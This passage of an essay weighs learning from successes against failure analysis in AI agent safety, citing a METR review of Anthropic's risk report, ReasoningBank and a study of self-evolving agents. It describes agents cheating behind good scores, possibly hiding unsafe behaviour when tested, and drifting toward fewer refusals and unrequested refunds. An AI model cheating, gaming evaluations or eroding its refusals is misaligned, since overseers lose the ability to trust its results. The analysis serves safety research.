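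This is the best argument for studying success in AI safety. It supports inspecting a random sample of successful runs as well as every serious failure. But the analyst needs to know what counts as cheating before reading the record, and will be looking for what went wrong behind an apparently good result, so in practice this is failure analysis applied to a wider set of cases.

It is also harder to find out how an agent worked than how a nurse did. Researchers can interview a nurse, watch the next shift, and ask colleagues whether the account is accurate. An agent can explain a decision on request, but the explanation may not match how it made the decision. In Bai and Ding's simulations, agents reported more workload and negative feeling in structured questionnaires as the tasks got harder, but seldom expressed strain in their written responses. Whatever the questionnaire answers mean, they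 differed from the written responses in the same run.

Reading every record would take too long, so developers will want other AI models to do much of it. People then have to supervise automation that supervises other automation, which Woods identifies as a new difficulty in aircraft cockpits.

The existing evidence applies more directly to the people who work with AI agents. An experienced engineer may keep a private list of commands that an agent must never run without an extra check, like the hospital secretary's checklist for patients on blood thinners. A company that reorganised the engineer's team without knowing about the list could lose a useful safeguard. Interviews and observation could reveal such a list, as they do in hospitals, but not how much harm it prevents.

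### Few observed harms

An October 2026 review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives reasons to doubt an argument an AI company might make: that because its models have already done a great deal of work without causing a catastrophe, it should study what it is doing right. The review covers part of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company claimed that its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July.

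METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, the absence of catastrophe is little evidence of which safety measures work, and a company that studied the period as a success could easily credit the wrong ones. The record would also become less reassuring with each more capable model.

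METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also came to think, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company with weak monitoring will observe few harms even if many occur, just as hospitals record few incidents when staff are afraid to report them.

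### Experiments with agents

AI agents are much easier to experiment on than hospitals. Researchers can give an agent the same task thousands of times, change one thing, and see what happens. They can reset the agent between runs so that earlier runs don't affect later ones, and they don't have to wait years for rare accidents.

Trials of AI agents can reach the sample sizes they need far more easily than workplace trials can. By the usual formula, detecting a fall in an agent's cheating rate from 4 to 2 percent would take about 1,140 runs per group, and a fall from 4 to 3 percent about 5,300. Comparing two kinds of weekly safety meeting could take almost 600 site-years per group. The runs need to cover many different tasks, though, because 5,000 runs of a single task would mostly show how the agent behaves on that task. Researchers also have to allow for the possibility that an agent behaves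 better when it can tell it is being tested. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluations.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that learn only from successful runs with agents that also learn from failures. Its agent judges whether each run succeeded, writes down a general lesson, and consults its lessons before later tasks. On 187 online shopping tasks, the agent completed 46.5 percent when it kept lessons only from successes and 49.7 percent when it also kept lessons from failures. For two older methods of storing experience, adding failures raised the completion rate from 40.6 to 41.7 percent in one and lowered it from 44.4 to 42.2 percent in the other.

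The result slightly favours learning from both successes and failures, but the difference is six tasks out of 187, which could be due to chance. More importantly, experiments like this usually measure whether the agent completed the task, not whether it did so safely. An agent that judges its own runs could also record a cheat as a success and then learn from it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about replacing failure analysis with learning from success. The researchers studied agents that improve themselves from experience, and found that accumulated memories could make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one example, a customer service agent learned from past cases that refunds earned high ratings, and began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. Those customers would presumably still have given high ratings,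 so the ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

A better experiment would measure safety directly. Researchers could give four groups of identical agents the same number of past examples: successes, failures, an equal mixture, or examples unrelated to the task. People would first check the examples for cheating. The researchers would then give the agents new tasks with opportunities to cheat or cause damage, and count how often they did so and how many tasks they completed. A fifth group could learn from unchecked successes. If it cheated more than the group given checked successes, the difference would directly estimate the danger of learning from successes judged only by their score.
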